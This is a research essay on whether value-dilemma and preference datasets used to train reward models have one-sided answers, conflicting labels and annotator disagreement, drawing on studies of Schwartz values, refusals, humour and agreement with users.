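Wang and colleagues still have a reasonable case for their check. They chose values that constrain each other, told the generator to write options for one side or the other, and had screened annotators review a random sample. They don't explain why they showed annotators the tags, but confirming a tag is quicker than assigning one. They also acknowledge that their value pairs don't capture the full complexity of human values, and call for larger human evaluations with annotators from more cultures.

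They could add that a tag only has to be right relative to the other options. C is bolder than B, so comparing the two gives the right result under either value, since a risk-taker should prefer C and a cautious person should prefer B. C's risk-taking tag therefore does little harm in training on such comparisons. This defence doesn't apply to the select-all test, which treats each option separately.

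A stricter check would be to hide the tags and rate each option twice, once for how well it suits someone who cares most about the first value and once for how well it suits someone who cares most about the second. An option that scored high on both would serve both values, and one that scored low on both would serve neither. Wang and colleagues could then replace "nearly all" with a number. Breaking that number down by value pair would show whether competition and collaboration are as separable as boldness and caution, and breaking it down by number of options would show whether items with five options have more compromises than those with two.

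Other researchers have used parts of such a check on their own dilemmas. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, annotators had to work out for themselves which decision better served a given value, and the options appeared in random order. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), AI validators name one primary value and up to four secondary ones for each side of a dilemma, so there is a record when an answer serves more than one value.

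For *RoleCDE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that play roles, four annotators rated the value conflict in all 7,957 groups of dilemmas as significant, moderate or not significant. In 32% of the groups, at least one annotator chose a lower rating than "significant", and the group went to arbitration. The annotators were judging how prominent the conflict was, not whether the options were one-sided, so the figure can't be used as an estimate for VCD. But a small sample and a yes-or-no question would have missed much of the doubt these ratings revealed.

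Wang and colleagues could also get most of the benefit without changing their question, by showing half the annotators each option with its original tag and the other half the same option with the opposite tag. If annotators reject "stay in the secure job" when it has a risk-taking tag, they are reading the options and not just accepting the tags. If they confirm C under both tags, C is two-sided. If they confirmed none of the roughly 700 sampled options under both tags, the true share of two-sided options would be below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence.

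## Whether real dilemmas have one-sided answers

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write each option in their dataset to serve a single value. People don't construct the dilemmas they bring to a chatbot this way, so opposed values may rarely conflict in those dilemmas, and the options may often serve both. If so, one-sided answers come mostly from the dataset's design, and writing answers more carefully won't do much to separate values in ordinary preference data.

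### Opposites and neighbours

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic values in a circle, in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is concern for people close to you, while universalism is concern for all people and for nature. In the summary by Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026, *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*), neighbouring values express compatible motives and opposite values express competing priorities. The values form four groups. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and usually hedonism) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Self-enhancement (achievement and power) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism).

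Two of Wang and colleagues' value pairs fit the circle well. Risk-taking versus risk-aversion is close to stimulation versus security, and competition versus collaboration is close to achievement versus benevolence. The other two pairs, immediate versus delayed gratification and intuition versus analysis, have no obvious place on it.

One-sided answers should be easier to write for opposite values, because whatever favours one tends to work against the other. But an answer can still serve both, as when someone leaves for the start-up with a year's savings. Neighbouring values such as benevolence and universalism can also have one-sided answers. Hiring a friend over a better-qualified stranger, for example, serves benevolence at the expense of universalism.

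### How often everyday dilemmas oppose values

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* has the most direct count of how often opposite values conflict in everyday dilemmas. Park and colleagues started with 200 dilemmas from MoReBench, a moral reasoning benchmark in which experts describe what good reasoning about each dilemma should consider. The experts also state what each dilemma is about, such as a conflict between obligations to housemates (refilling a shared filter) and to work (arriving on time).

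OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each read every dilemma and named the value that best explained each side. They had to rely on the experts' description of the conflict, not their own reading. The models chose from nine values because Park and colleagues left out hedonism, which falls between two groups.

GPT-5.5 put the two sides at opposite poles in 57 of the 200 dilemmas, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 49. Most of the others involved conflicts between what Park and colleagues call neighbouring values. The most common conflict was between benevolence and security (42 dilemmas), for instance when caring for one person threatens a family's stability. Benevolence conflicted with self-direction in 22 dilemmas and with universalism in another 22.

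These pairs are only loosely "neighbouring". Benevolence and universalism are adjacent on the circle, but benevolence and security are three places apart, and opposite values are only five apart. The count may therefore understate the opposition in some of the remaining dilemmas.

The two models classified 172 of the 200 dilemmas the same way, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. The published totals imply that in each of the other 28, only one model labeled the values as opposite poles. Both models applied that label to 39 dilemmas, and at least one did to 67. On this evidence, about a fifth to a third of the dilemmas oppose values in Schwartz's sense.

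Park and colleagues then applied further filters to find dilemmas suitable for their own study.

| Requirement, added to those above it | Dilemmas left |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Both models place the two sides at opposite poles | 39 |
| Both models name the same two values | 37 |
| Both models rate the values a good fit | 25 |
| Both models judge the dilemma everyday and open to reasonable disagreement | 18 |

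The final count of 18 dilemmas is too low to estimate how common opposed values are. The last filter can remove a dilemma that does oppose two values if it is unusual or one option is plainly wrong.

Another limitation of the count is that GPT-4 wrote these dilemmas, rather than people drawing on their own lives. MoReBench took them from *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024), a dataset of 1,360 dilemmas, 80 on each of 17 topics. GPT-4 started from short descriptions of everyday actions, such as staying at a stable job, from a collection based on Reddit posts. Its instructions asked for an ethical dilemma but didn't specify opposed values. The count therefore suggests what a model writes when asked only for a dilemma. Chiu and colleagues compared 90 of the dilemmas with the Reddit posts they most resembled and judged about half to be similar.

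Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, studied 5,728 real dilemmas posted on four Reddit advice forums. On the careers forum, security often clashed with growth and self-actualisation. This is close to a conflict between opposite poles and matches the start-up question. On the forums for women's, men's and friendship advice, security typically clashed with respect, connection or commitment. These conflicts look more like the ones between benevolence and security that were most common in MoReBench. How often dilemmas involve opposed values probably depends heavily on the subject, and career advice is a likely place to find them.

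However, Chen and colleagues' method would miss many two-sided options. Their source data had already reduced each post to two options, which leaves little room for compromises. They then required GPT-4o to name one core value for each option, because they assumed every option had a dominant one. In their example, moving to a city stands for fulfilment and staying in a small town for stability. Someone might also move because jobs in the city are more secure, but the single label would omit that reason.

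Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels while seeing GPT-4o's label and explanation. They accepted 92%, with high agreement between them (a kappa of 0.833). But an appropriate label can still be incomplete. For example, "fulfilment" may be a good description of why someone would move, but not the only one.

### An option doesn't fix the value behind it

Park and colleagues also tested whether people can defend an option by appealing to the value that normally opposes it. GPT-5.5 rewrote each of the 18 remaining dilemmas as a short message to a chatbot and wrote four replies, two recommending each option. For each option, one reply was "matched", appealing to the value that naturally favours it, and the other was "crossed", appealing to the opposing value. GPT-5.5 had to argue without hedging and, in the crossed replies, without conceding anything to the value it argued against.

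One dilemma resembles the start-up question. A senior finance employee with a partner and two children has been offered an art residency in another city and would have to quit immediately to accept it. The matched argument for staying is that the family's security depends on the salary and insurance. The crossed argument for staying is based on self-direction, because the employee could decide when and how to begin an art career instead of accepting someone else's deadline. A crossed argument for leaving is that the family's long-term security depends on a parent having work they can sustain physically and mentally.

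GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, labeled each reply as appealing to the first value, the second, both equally or neither, without seeing which value was intended. It identified the intended value in all 36 matched replies and 32 of the 36 crossed ones. If it had relied on the recommendation alone, it would have labeled every argument for staying as an appeal to security and got the crossed replies wrong.

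This doesn't prove that both options truly serve both values, because a skilled writer can connect almost any choice to almost any value, and GPT-5.5 had instructions to do so. But the crossed arguments don't seem to have been much weaker than the matched ones. In the eight dilemmas that Park and colleagues eventually used, GPT-4.1-mini rated the crossed arguments 4.00 out of 5 for persuasiveness on average, and the matched ones 4.06. Park and colleagues didn't use persuasiveness to choose these dilemmas. One small model's ratings are limited evidence, though, and people might find some of the crossed arguments contrived.

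Human annotators, who also didn't see the intended values, identified the recommended option 98% of the time. Park and colleagues report that annotators identified the intended value in 92% of matched replies, 88% of crossed replies and 94% of replies overall. These last three figures can't all be right, because an overall rate can't exceed the rates for both of its parts. Still, all three suggest that most readers could recognise the value in a single reply.

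Annotators found it harder to tell apart two replies that recommended the same option for different reasons. On a scale from 1 (same reason) to 5 (clearly different reasons), their ratings averaged 3.02, and only 24% were 4 or 5. GPT-4.1-mini had passed only pairs that it rated at least 4 on a similar scale. People comparing two answers may notice what each recommends much more than the values behind it.

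Some dilemmas still allowed a compromise after strict filtering. GPT-4.1-mini labeled the two options as only "partly" mutually exclusive in three of the final eight dilemmas. In one of these, a painter whose parents want them to get a conventional job could work part-time and keep painting.

The main study gives another reason not to infer people's values from the options they prefer. Park and colleagues gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them replies from three AI advisers. The first adviser recommended the option that matched the person's stronger value and appealed to that value. The second recommended the same option but appealed to the weaker value. The third appealed to the stronger value but recommended the opposite option. When asked which adviser they would want to consult, people chose the third 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%.

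Someone who inferred these people's values from the recommendations they preferred would therefore be wrong in 40% of cases. If people had chosen advisers at random, the inference would have been wrong 33% of the time. The reasons in the replies weren't much more informative. People chose replies that appealed to their stronger value 71% of the time, but two of the three advisers appealed to that value, so random choice would have given 67%.

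This may have innocent explanations. People may consult an adviser to hear the other side, and a questionnaire can leave out the values that matter in a particular dilemma. Annotators who pick the better of two answers face a somewhat different question, but a preference dataset also records which reply someone liked, and people can like a reply for equally varied reasons.

Whether an answer is one-sided therefore depends on its reasons as well as its recommendation. A short answer like "Stay in the secure job" leaves readers to supply their own reason, while a paragraph that recommends staying can appeal clearly to security or to independence.

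### How other datasets attach values to answers

Chiu and colleagues did not assume that every option has only one value. For each action, they had GPT-4 write a short story about what could go wrong, name the people affected, and list the values involved for each person. In one dilemma, a guest has to decide whether to eat a dish that a friend cooked but the guest dislikes. Eating it reflects the friend's care, while refusing reflects the guest's honesty.

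The published instructions don't stop GPT-4 from listing the same value under both actions. Respect could easily belong on both lists here, because the guest might respect the friend's effort by eating or respect the friend by telling the truth. This overlap does little harm to Chiu and colleagues' scores. They count how often a value appears under the actions a model chooses and subtract how often it appears under those it rejects, so a value listed under both cancels out. This is fairer to two-sided options than a format that requires a single tag.

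Longer lists of values can also obscure which value influenced a choice. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) discusses a dilemma from the dataset in which Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosure is labeled with honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, while keeping quiet is labeled with self, independence and privacy. If a model chooses disclosure, a simple count credits all six values equally, even though only one may have influenced the choice.

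Nair and Wang instead use TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team-based video games. They treat each value as a player and each list as a team. After every choice, the algorithm updates its estimate of how strongly the model prefers each value, along with its uncertainty. A value gets a high rating if the model keeps choosing lists that contain it, even as the other values in those lists change. The method needs values to appear in varied combinations, because if honesty and courage always appeared together, it couldn't separate their effects on the model's choices.

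Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) create this problem on purpose in *Deep Value Benchmark*. Their benchmark shows a language model choices made by an imaginary user who always prefers one combination of value and style. For example, the user might choose AI assistants that avoid harm and give frequent updates over assistants that correct past errors and give few updates. The test then swaps the styles, so that the assistant that avoids harm gives few updates. On average, nine models predicted the choice that matched the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised this to only 33%. The models were predicting from examples in a prompt, not trained on the choices as reward models would be, but they faced the same ambiguity.

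Ashkinaze and colleagues also checked that people could recognise the values in their options. Raters were given two combinations of value and style and had to match them to two options. They were right in 205 of 210 trials, or 98%. This is a better check than asking people to confirm a visible tag, because raters had to work out which combination belonged to which option. But they could have done so from the style alone. For example, a rater looking for frequent updates could find the right option without thinking about harm.

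Another check removed most of this problem. Raters learned only which of two values a user preferred, then predicted which option the user would choose or answered "unsure". They picked the intended option in 182 of 200 trials (91%).

Neither result shows that the options are one-sided, because people in a matching task only choose which option fits a description better. A plan with some adventure in it can still be the more cautious of two. Ashkinaze and colleagues also took their Schwartz values from security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, no two of which are opposites. People can evidently match options to compatible values, so high accuracy doesn't show that the values are opposed.

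*RoleCDE* sets values that follow ordinary ethics against opposing values that suit an AI agent's role. Four annotators rated these conflicts, and their ratings had pairwise correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. The annotators therefore tended to rate the same conflicts higher, but one could still have given consistently lower ratings than another. Each rating also covers a whole group of dilemmas rather than a single option.

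One group leader reviewed the disputed groups and made the final decisions, apparently without removing any group. The finished benchmark has 23,871 dilemmas, exactly three for every group that the annotators rated.

Chetvergov and colleagues measured how much people disagree when they label texts without seeing a suggested label. They collected 1,000 short Russian texts, each with a reference label naming one of Schwartz's ten values. Two people labelled each text independently, with definitions of the values available. Both chose the reference label for 61.1% of the texts, and at least one did for 95%. The two people agreed on 62.4% of the texts (kappa = 0.582).

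These texts should have been easy, because Chetvergov and colleagues kept only those on which two AI models had agreed, then took the highest-scoring examples of each value. Before this selection, the two models had agreed on only about a third of the 43,165 texts that both labelled. One of them could answer that a text expressed no value, and did so for 12% to 31% of texts, depending on which value the other model had chosen.

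For 339 of the final texts, one person chose the reference label and the other chose something else. Some of these disagreements probably come from mistakes, but others may arise because the text expresses two values. Because everyone had to choose a single main value, the labels can't distinguish the two cases.

Language models' mistakes on the same texts support Schwartz's distinction between neighbouring and opposite values. Across 20 models, half of the mistakes involved confusing neighbouring values, about twice as many as expected from each model's tendency to overuse certain labels. Only 6.4% involved confusing opposite values, compared with an expected 10.8%. Universalism was particularly hard to recognise, and the models mistook it for benevolence 29.5% of the time. Single-value labels are therefore likely to be more reliable for opposite values than for the neighbouring values that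 many everyday dilemmas involve.

### What a sound test would include

The first requirement is to hide the intended labels from annotators. Chetvergov and colleagues did this, as did Park and colleagues, so their annotators' agreement with the labels is real evidence. Wang and colleagues' annotators saw the tags, and the two researchers who checked the Reddit labels also saw them.

Annotators also need to be able to answer "both" or "neither", so that they don't have to classify a compromise as favoring one side. Park and colleagues let their AI judge give these answers, but their human annotators had to rate each reply on a six-point scale with no midpoint. Ashkinaze and colleagues' "unsure" answer isn't a substitute, since someone can be sure that an option serves both values.

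The test should report agreement beyond what chance would produce, and report it separately for the answer "both". Suppose two annotators each judge 1,000 options. Each puts 475 on the first side and 475 on the second, and answers "both" for 50. If they never answer "both" for the same option but agree on all the others, they disagree on 100 options. Their agreement is 90% and chance agreement is about 45%, so

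$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.454}{1 - 0.454} \approx 0.82.$$

This would usually count as excellent agreement, even though they never once agreed on which options were two-sided.

Finally, the test needs a separate result for each option so that researchers know which ones to remove. An average of 95% could mean that a few annotators made scattered mistakes, or that one option in 20 is thoroughly two-sided. Park and colleagues required annotators to identify both the value and the recommendation at least 85% of the time for each reply. With about five judgments per reply, a single wrong answer would usually make the reply fail.

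They also checked whether annotators who held a value recognised it more often than those who didn't, and allowed a difference of at most five percentage points. This check is useful for opposed values, because a bold annotator and a cautious one may disagree about whether a year's savings makes a plan safe.

None of these datasets both meets all the requirements and uses human annotators. Park and colleagues' dataset comes closest, but its annotators judged replies each written to appeal to one of two values, and they could not mark a reply as appealing to both.

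### Choosing opposites on purpose

Someone who builds a dataset like Wang and colleagues' can reply that opposite values isolate what the researcher wants to measure, and that the dataset isn't meant to represent everyday life. If a model recommends the same thing to a bold person and a cautious one, it has clearly failed to respond to the difference between them. If their values were compatible, the same advice might be right for both, and the result would be hard to interpret.

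Park and colleagues chose dilemmas in which each value clearly favours a different option, because they expected replies based on neighbouring values to be hard to tell apart. They accept that their dilemmas therefore represent "one slice" of everyday ones, and that their findings may not apply to others.

This is a good defence of a test, but a weaker one of a plan to remove conflicts from preference data by writing one-sided answers. Such a plan would suit career questions like the one about the start-up better than most questions about friends and family, where the competing values are often compatible and the best advice may serve both.

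## Whether widely used preference datasets contradict one another

Developers train reward models on large collections of ordinary requests, often several combined, and rarely on dilemmas like the start-up question. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of one such mixture, RLHFlow. It has about 796,000 comparisons, including about 115,000 from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, 93,000 from Reddit and 27,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Even if each dataset is consistent, the mixture is contradictory if the people who judged the answers in different datasets wanted opposite things.

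### What the datasets contain

Five sources of preference data come up repeatedly in research on this question.

| Dataset | Who judged | What they asked about | Where the answers came from | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Everyday text tasks, or requests meant to provoke harmful replies | Mainly Anthropic's own models | The more helpful of two replies, or the more harmful |
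| LMArena | Visitors to a public website | Anything they liked | Usually two different models | A vote between two answers |
| PRISM | A demographically diverse group | Often contentious topics, such as abortion | 21 models | A score from 1 to 100 for each answer |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | Topics that touch on their values | One model, told to write answers with diverse values | The best of four answers |
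| Reddit | Reddit users | Other users' posts | Comments on the post | Upvotes |

For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations and compare two replies at every turn. A crowdworker might ask for help editing a document in the helpfulness task, or planning a bank robbery in the harmlessness task. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) compared the base portions of the helpfulness and harmlessness data and found that they share under 1% of their prompts and never give the same pair of answers opposite labels. Any conflict between the two datasets is therefore in the general qualities they favour.

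LMArena is also known as Chatbot Arena. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) explains that in PRISM and Community Alignment, the person who wrote the prompt also judged the answers. A Community Alignment label doesn't show how that person would rank the three answers they didn't choose.

### Finding out what people chose

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues looked for differences between chosen and rejected answers without deciding in advance what those might be. They analysed the five datasets above, PKU-SafeRLHF, and a mixture that other researchers assembled to train the Tulu 3 language models. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions, because correctness could outweigh everything else.

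The first step is to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a list that captures how the two answers differ, but a person can't tell from the numbers what the difference is.

To make these differences readable, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that summarises each difference with 32 numbers, called features, and then tries to reconstruct the difference from them. Only about four of the 32 can be non-zero for a typical pair, which encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable kind of difference. A feature for jokes, for example, would be positive when answer A jokes more, negative when B does, and zero when neither does.

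The features have no names at this point, so OpenAI's GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes how the answers differ. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then judges which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep a feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values.

Finally, they fit a separate regression for each feature:

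$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count between the answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The regression estimates $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ from the labels. It includes $\ell$ because people in many datasets favour longer answers, and the estimated effect of a feature common in long answers would otherwise include the effect of length.

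Each result is a change in win rate, meaning answer A's predicted chance of beating answer B when A has more of the feature, minus its chance when B has more. For example, a change of −31 points for refusing means that an answer that refuses beats one that doesn't about 34.5% of the time and loses 65.5% of the time.

These are correlations. People may not have chosen an answer because of the feature, but a reward model can learn the association anyway.

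### What a dataset can show

The regression is the only step that uses labels. Movva and colleagues call the differences found before it "measurable preferences", because labels could reveal a preference about them. They call the features that predict the labels "expressed preferences". If a dataset never pairs a bold answer with a cautious one, its labels can't show which people prefer or contradict another dataset's labels on that point.

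PRISM and Community Alignment show how much contradictions between preference datasets depend on the answers people are given to compare. Both gave people the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's answers came from many models and often differ in whether they engage with a topic at all. Community Alignment's answers differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or emphasise the environment.

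Community Alignment also has the features closest to the values in the start-up question. The win rate is 17 points higher for answers that promote traditional, cautious choices and respect authority, and 13 points higher for those that stress gradual preparation before acting. The nearest equivalent on Reddit, suggesting cautious alternatives instead of specific products or bold actions, lowers the win rate by 4 points, which may be noise. So there is little evidence here that datasets disagree about risk, partly because most of them hardly measure it.

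A feature named after a value can also mislead. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues thought this was probably because sustainability had little to do with the requests. Someone who asked for stylish outfits for a formal event got advice about renting clothes and buying second-hand. The annotators may care about the environment and still have wanted an answer to their question.

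### Refusals and harm

The most striking conflict is over refusals. The table gives the most relevant feature that Movva and colleagues found in each dataset.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 | 23% |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines | +10 | 15% |
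| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |

The labels favour answering in the first three datasets and refusing in the last two, but the requests differ. PRISM's participants wanted a chatbot to discuss subjects like abortion and religion. The LMArena pairs with the strongest refusals mostly involve sexual or grotesque fiction, while the HH-RLHF feature concerns violence and crime. Someone could, without contradiction, want a chatbot to discuss abortion, write lurid stories and refuse to help with a burglary.

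The LMArena result also depends on which feature is used. Avoiding sexual descriptions and roleplay lowers the win rate by 14 points, even after Movva and colleagues control for refusals. Producing explicit content instead of refusing sounds like nearly the opposite feature, but it raises the win rate by only 1 point. The short names evidently leave out some of what the features measure.

The method is particularly weak on HH-RLHF because its features describe only the answers. A refusal is usually good in the harmlessness half and bad in the helpfulness half, so a feature that ignores the prompt averages these opposite judgments. When predicting labels, the features achieve 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing on average across the datasets, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Accounting for how prompts and answers interact improved predictions from embeddings more on HH-RLHF than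 on most datasets. This fits Bai and colleagues' suggestion that a reward model may first identify the type of request.

A second method applies the same list of traits to every dataset. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which answer in each pair showed more of each of 40 traits. It applied this method to LMArena, PRISM and MultiPref. In MultiPref, two experts and two non-experts had judged each pair.

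They then compared these judgments with people's choices. Their version of Cohen's kappa assumes 50% agreement by chance, so it can be converted into the share of people who chose the answer with more of the trait. For example, a kappa of −0.75 means that 12.5% chose that answer. The table covers only pairs in which one answer showed more of the trait.

| Trait | LMArena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
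| Refuses to answer | 12.5% | 33.5% | 59% |
| Contains less harmful information | 33.5% | 68.5% | 66.5% |
| Is more offensive | 87% | 28.5% | 15% |

Both methods show that LMArena voters strongly dislike refusals and that PRISM's participants usually prefer a substantive answer. The second row is better evidence of a conflict over values because it separates refusing from avoiding harm. PRISM's participants disliked refusals but preferred the less harmful answer about two-thirds of the time, while LMArena voters preferred the more harmful one about as often.

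However, such pairs are rare. One answer refused more than the other in 7% of LMArena pairs, and one was more offensive in 70 of 10,000. Findeis and colleagues therefore multiply kappa by the share of pairs in which the trait matters, and call the result "strength". By this measure, structured formatting (0.17) affects LMArena choices much more than refusals do (−0.05). They conclude that the three datasets encourage broadly similar traits, with some exceptions. Movva and colleagues' figure of −31 points is consistent with this, because it measures the effect of a refusal when one occurs.

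### Jokes and informality

Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset, so a feature in one may have no exact counterpart in another. To compare datasets directly, they chose 12 broadly applicable features and sampled 10,000 random pairs from each of the five datasets in the first table. They had GPT-5-mini mark which answer in each pair, if either, had more of each feature. They then calculated the change in win rate as before, leaving out features that were too rare in a dataset.

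Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal, expressive tone raised it on LMArena but lowered it in PRISM, where tone had the largest effect of the 12 features. Refusing harmful requests wasn't one of those features, so the paper's best-known conflict, which is over such refusals, doesn't come from this comparison.

Findeis and colleagues also find that preferences about tone differ between the datasets. When one answer used more casual language, people chose it 60% of the time on LMArena and 35% of the time in PRISM. They chose the more humorous answer 69% of the time on LMArena and 42% of the time in PRISM, though the answers differed in humour in only 5% of LMArena pairs and 1% of PRISM pairs. The two methods give the same direction, but Findeis and colleagues find only a slight overall effect of casual language on LMArena, with a strength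 of 0.02.

The result may also depend on which AI model does the judging. In a separate test, Findeis and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat with the older GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Flash found almost no difference in how casual they were (a strength of 0.03), but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 found a large one (0.63). Using one judge for all five datasets makes the comparison consistent, but other models or people might rate informality differently.

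These conflicts probably reflect differences in style and setting more than differences in values. The same person could vote for a joke under a light-hearted Reddit post and against one in a discussion of abortion. Findeis and colleagues similarly say that the same annotators may encourage different traits in different contexts. A reward model receives the prompt, so it could in principle learn when jokes are appropriate. It has less information to learn this from if a similar question appears in both datasets and the labels differ only because of the website.

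### Agreeing with the user

Some conflicts are harder to classify. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, Reddit users preferred answers that took a critical stance and emphasised negative consequences, while Community Alignment's annotators disliked them. The difference could reflect how much each group values candour or encouragement, or that people expect different things from strangers on a forum than from a chatbot.

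Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether people preferred answers that agreed with the user in HH-RLHF, LMArena and Community Alignment. They used Gemini 3 Flash to rate how far each answer agreed with a claim the user had made, from strongly challenging it to explicitly endorsing it. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in LMArena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

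Part of this difference comes from how often the answers being compared were equally agreeable, since these ties can't show whether people prefer agreeableness. Ties made up 70% of comparisons in Community Alignment, 52% in LMArena and 40% in HH-RLHF. In the remaining comparisons, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and LMArena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

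The gap is much wider for moral and interpersonal claims that the AI grader judged invalid. For these claims, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in LMArena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Community Alignment figure has no published margin of error and may not differ from zero, but its difference from the LMArena figure is harder to attribute to chance.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues think differences in the annotators' tasks explain some of the contrast. An LMArena voter judges replies to their own message and may pick whichever they personally like. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers played the part of users, and Community Alignment's annotators may have been thinking more about values. If so, one person could give opposite labels in two datasets without changing their mind about honesty or kindness.

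### Human and AI labels

When datasets contain different prompts, it is hard to tell whether a conflict between them comes from the people or the prompts. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) avoid this problem in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* by comparing human choices with those of three AI models on the same pairs. They trained a single autoencoder on about 27,700 comparisons from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM.

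All three AI models tended to prefer answers that focus on "concrete structures, traditions, and measurable processes", while people tended to prefer answers that embrace flexibility or uncertainty. This difference resembles the opposition between conservation and openness to change in Schwartz's theory, though a taste for concrete advice could also explain it. The AI models and people also differed over refusals. Answering an inappropriate or harmful request, rather than refusing it, had an effect on the win rate that was about six points less favourable when GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers than when people did.

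This matters because developers also mix human labels with AI labels. The largest part of RLHFlow is UltraFeedback, whose 340,000 comparisons were labelled by GPT-4. Wedgwood and colleagues' results show that labels can conflict even when the prompts and answers are identical. But they tested newer models, so their results don't establish that UltraFeedback contains the same preferences.

### Changing the labels

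Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to change what a reward model learns from LMArena. They trained one from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, and tested it on the safety items in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Its accuracy was 8.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. The model had learned to prefer unsafe answers quite reliably, which suggests that LMArena's labels on safety are fairly consistent with one another and conflict much more with the benchmark's.

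They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. Flipping 1,000 pairs raised accuracy on the safety items to 46.2% and didn't significantly change accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions. The two LMArena releases they drew on contain roughly 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small number of labels had a large effect. A conflict that affects only a few per cent of pairs may therefore still matter.

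Flipping a label also replaces the voter's judgment with the researcher's. This is easy to defend when the request is dangerous. It is harder to defend when people can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should comply, as with one of Movva and colleagues' examples, a request for a comic interview hinting that a plane-crash survivor ate the other passengers.

The experiment repaired one dataset. Movva and colleagues infer from comparing datasets that mixing them "may encode contradictory signals", but they didn't train a reward model on a mixture. If they had combined LMArena with HH-RLHF, the labels might have cancelled out, or the reward model might have learned to favor refusals when users ask for help with crimes and still favor lurid fiction when they ask for that. Testing this would require training reward models on each dataset alone and on both together, then measuring accuracy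 separately for each kind of request.

Whether the labels conflict would also depend on which datasets are combined. The listed sources for RLHFlow's mixture don't include LMArena or the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, so the mixture avoids the starkest conflict over refusals. But it combines Reddit data with HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, so it may contain opposite labels about jokes.

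## Whether disagreement between annotators is about values

When two datasets conflict, it is hard to tell why, because the prompts, the answers and the people usually all differ. The cause is easier to find when several people judge the same two answers under the same instructions. If the pooling view is right, opposed values are seldom the reason these people disagree. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that people can also disagree because a prompt is ambiguous or because they interpret it differently, so disagreements that aren't about values aren't always mistakes.

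### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Most of the requests being answered came from real users. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could call one answer slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between two scores served as the preference. This dataset has about 12,000 pairs, including some that the original release left out because annotators disagreed so much.

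Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different answers, unless all their preferences were slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. Some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% of all pairs in HelpSteer2.

To find out why, they read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). A pair can have several causes, so the percentages in each column below add up to about 160%.

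| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
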